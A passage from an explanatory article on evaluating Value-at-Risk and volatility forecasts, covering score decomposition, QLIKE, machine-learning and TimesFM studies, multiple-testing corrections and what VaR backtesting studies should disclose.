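Miscalibration is the improvement from the first score to the second, and measures how much a simple correction would help. Discrimination is the improvement from the third score to the second, and measures how well the forecasts distinguish risky days from quiet ones. The third score, called uncertainty, is the same for every forecaster. The first score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty.

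Dimitriadis and Puke applied this to futures on the S&P 500 over 3,617 days from 2008 to 2021. They compared historical simulation with a 250-day window, a GARCH model and a heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which predicts volatility from its daily, weekly and monthly averages measured with intraday prices. The GARCH and HAR forecasts used normal multipliers. The results for the 99% VaR were as follows, with an uncertainty of 5.58 in each case:

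| Forecast | Breach rate | p-value for calibration | Average quantile loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.3% | 0.321 | 5.11 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| GARCH | 1.8% | 0.006 | 4.09 | 0.15 | 1.64 |
| HAR | 2.3% | 0.003 | 4.02 | 0.27 | 1.83 |

Historical simulation was the only forecast that passed the calibration test, but it had by far the worst score. It did just 8% better than a constant VaR chosen with hindsight, whereas HAR did 28% better. HAR and GARCH both scored significantly better than historical simulation, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

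The decomposition also shows which forecast is worth repairing. A linear correction would lower HAR's score by about 7% and historical simulation's by less than 2%. HAR's main fault is that its limit is too low, which a larger multiplier could fix. Historical simulation lacks information about current volatility, which rescaling cannot supply. These gains are somewhat overstated because the correction uses the same data as the test. Some of HAR's miscalibration may also come from its parameters, which Dimitriadis and Puke estimated on 2000–2007 data and then left unchanged for 14 years.

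Dimitriadis and Puke see a potentially serious shortcoming in bank regulation because it can accept historical simulation and reject a better forecast. But a VaR with a breach rate of 2.3% understates risk, so a supervisor would be right to require a correction before accepting it. Historical simulation had a p-value of 0.321 in one backtest, but two versions of the dynamic quantile test rejected it, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.004, as did a one-sided binomial test like Basel's, with a p-value of 0.024.

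### Judging volatility directly

Realised variance lets an analyst judge a volatility forecast without a VaR. It is the sum of squared returns over short intervals within a day, often five minutes. If returns are independent and normal and volatility is constant during a trading day of nearly 23 hours, realised variance from five-minute returns has a standard error of about 9% of the true variance, compared with 141% for a single squared daily return. Realised variance is less suitable for shares that trade only in the daytime, because it leaves out the overnight price changes that a daily VaR must cover.

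Write RV for realised variance and σ̂² for the variance forecast. Two common scores are

squared error = (RV − σ̂²)², and

QLIKE = RV/σ̂² − ln(RV/σ̂²) − 1.

QLIKE is named after the quasi-likelihood, which forecasters maximise when they fit volatility models. Both scores are lowest on average when the forecast equals the true variance, even though RV is noisy, as long as RV is right on average.

Squared error and QLIKE weight errors differently. If RV is 1, a forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 and a forecast of 2 has a squared error of 1. If RV and both forecasts are four times as large, the squared errors are 16 times as large, so turbulent days dominate the average. QLIKE depends only on the ratio of RV to the forecast, so the level of volatility doesn't affect it. It is 0.31 when the forecast is half of RV and 0.19 when the forecast is double RV, so it penalises understatement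 more than overstatement.

QLIKE and squared error score the volatility forecast, whereas quantile loss scores the VaR calculated from it, which also depends on the multiplier. They can therefore rank forecasts differently. In the earlier Student-t example with the normal multiplier, quantile loss at 99% is lower for the volatility forecast that is 12% too high, while QLIKE is lower for the correct one. Quantile loss is the better guide for a bank setting a 99% limit with that multiplier, and QLIKE is better for someone who needs volatility itself, for example to price options.

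Testing both the variance forecasts and the VaR based on them can help locate a fault. In Dimitriadis and Puke's data, the GARCH variance forecasts passed the calibration test with a p-value of 0.991, but the 99% VaR based on them failed with a p-value of 0.006. The likely cause is the normal multiplier used to convert volatility into VaR. HAR had a better QLIKE than GARCH, 1.78 compared with 2.52, even though the calibration test rejected HAR's variance forecasts.

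### Machine-learning forecasts

*A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev, 2022) compared HAR models with penalised regressions, decision-tree methods and neural networks on the shares in the Dow Jones index. The machine-learning methods predicted realised variance better, even when they used only the three volatility averages in the basic HAR model. Adding predictors improved their forecasts further, but did little for the HAR models or made them worse, unless the researchers penalised large coefficients.

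When they turned the forecasts into VaRs, machine learning still did better, but the differences were smaller and less significant. We would expect a smaller advantage if they scored the VaRs by quantile loss, which changes little when a volatility forecast moves a few percent closer to the truth. The machine learning VaRs also had correct unconditional and conditional coverage.

*Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting* (Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen, 2024) tests TimesFM, a Google model with 200 million parameters. Google trained it on about 100 billion data points from areas such as web searches, electricity use and weather, but on no financial data. The May 2025 version covers the S&P 100 index and 91 of its shares, with 2,268 daily forecasts for each from 2015 to 2023.

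Their main measure is the actual-to-expected ratio, x/(pT), which should be 1. The next table shows how much closer to 1 the ratio was, on average, for a version of TimesFM fine-tuned on share returns than for two competitors. The GAS model updates the VaR directly after each day's return.

| VaR | Advantage over GAS | p-value | Advantage over historical simulation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
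| 99% | 0.096 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.250 |
| 97.5% | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| 95% | 0.014 | 0.071 | 0.045 | under 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.021 | under 0.001 |

Goel and colleagues' results are weaker than their conclusion that the fine-tuned model consistently beats traditional methods on this ratio. At 99%, the model's advantage over historical simulation could easily be due to chance. They also count the 95% VaR as a significant win over GAS, although the p-value is 0.071. The p-values are probably also too low, because the test treats the shares as independent when many of them have breaches on the same days.

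The ratio is also a poor measure of forecasting skill. With 23 expected breaches, the ratio for a correct 99% VaR would differ from 1 by about 0.17 on average, just by chance. The ratio can also favour historical simulation, whose VaR distinguishes poorly between calm and turbulent days. On quantile loss, the fine-tuned TimesFM performed about as well as GAS. That is impressive for a model with no financial data in its original training, but it does not show that TimesFM forecasts risk better. The comparison may even have favoured TimesFM, because the researchers fitted GAS and the GARCH models only once, on 2005–2014 data.

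### Many tests and selective reporting

If an analyst runs twenty independent tests of correct models at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The opposite problem arises when a researcher wants a model to pass. If a volatility forecast is 20% too low, Kupiec's test rejects the resulting 99% VaR in 67% of years. But over five independent test years, the model has an 86% chance of passing at least once. A researcher who can also choose the confidence level, estimation window, refit schedule and loss function has many more chances to get a pass, although results from overlapping designs are not independent.

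The choice of test can matter just as much. When Nolde and Ziegel added recent breaches to a general test of the 99% VaR, the test rejected every model in their simulation, including the optimal forecast. They suspected that the usual approximation was poor in that case.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With twenty tests, the level for each falls from 5% to 0.25%. In a one-sided test of a 99% VaR over 250 days, this raises the cut-off from six breaches to nine. It also reduces the chance of detecting a volatility forecast that is 20% too low from 80% to 38%.

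An analyst who tests hundreds of shares may accept a few false rejections as long as most are right. The false discovery rate is the expected share of rejections that are false. To limit it to 5% with N tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest m for which the mth p-value is at most 5% × m/N, and rejects the m models with the smallest p-values. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30, it rejects the first four models, while Bonferroni's correction rejects only the first. The 5% limit holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. Ardia and Hoogerheide made a similar allowance in their study of S&P 500 shares.

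The model confidence set compares many forecasts by their losses without testing every pair separately. The analyst starts with all the models and tests whether their expected losses are equal. If the test rejects, the analyst drops the worst model and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. With a long enough sample and tests at the 5% level, the remaining models include the best one with at least 95% probability. If the data contain little information, almost every model will remain. Even the best model in the set may be poor, so the procedure does not replace a validation test.

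Chen and Zhou (2026), in *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting*, test one VaR method on many assets at once. With 100 assets and 250 days, a correct 99% VaR produces about 250 breaches in total, compared with 2.5 per asset. But a test of the total can miss errors that cancel, such as too many breaches for half the assets and too few for the rest.

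Chen and Zhou therefore pool the breaches in overlapping groups of assets, calculate a test statistic for each group and use the largest statistic. Errors in the assets' breach rates can cancel within a group, but they can't cancel in every group if the group size and the number of assets have no common factor. Suppose the breach rates of four assets differ from the target by +1, −1, +1 and −1 percentage points. The errors cancel in every group of two neighbours, counting the last asset as next to the first, but in no group of three.

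The cut-off comes from multiplying each day's pooled results by a random number, recalculating the largest statistic and repeating this many times. All assets share the same random number on a given day, which preserves the dependence between them. The theory still requires this dependence to fade quickly when the assets are put in a suitable order, which is doubtful for shares because they tend to fall together in a crash. A rejection also doesn't identify which assets have a wrong VaR.

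No correction works if readers don't know how many tests the researchers ran. A study that compares VaR forecasts should therefore disclose:

- every model, confidence level, estimation window, refit schedule and test period the researchers tried, including those they dropped;
- which of these choices they made before seeing the test results;
- the number of test days, and the actual and expected breaches for each forecast;
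- the average quantile loss of each forecast and of a simple benchmark, with standard errors for the differences;
- how they chose the multiplier and, if they scored volatility directly, how they measured realised variance;
- the number of tests, with p-values before and after any correction;
- the daily VaR forecasts and returns, so that others can apply tests that the researchers left out.
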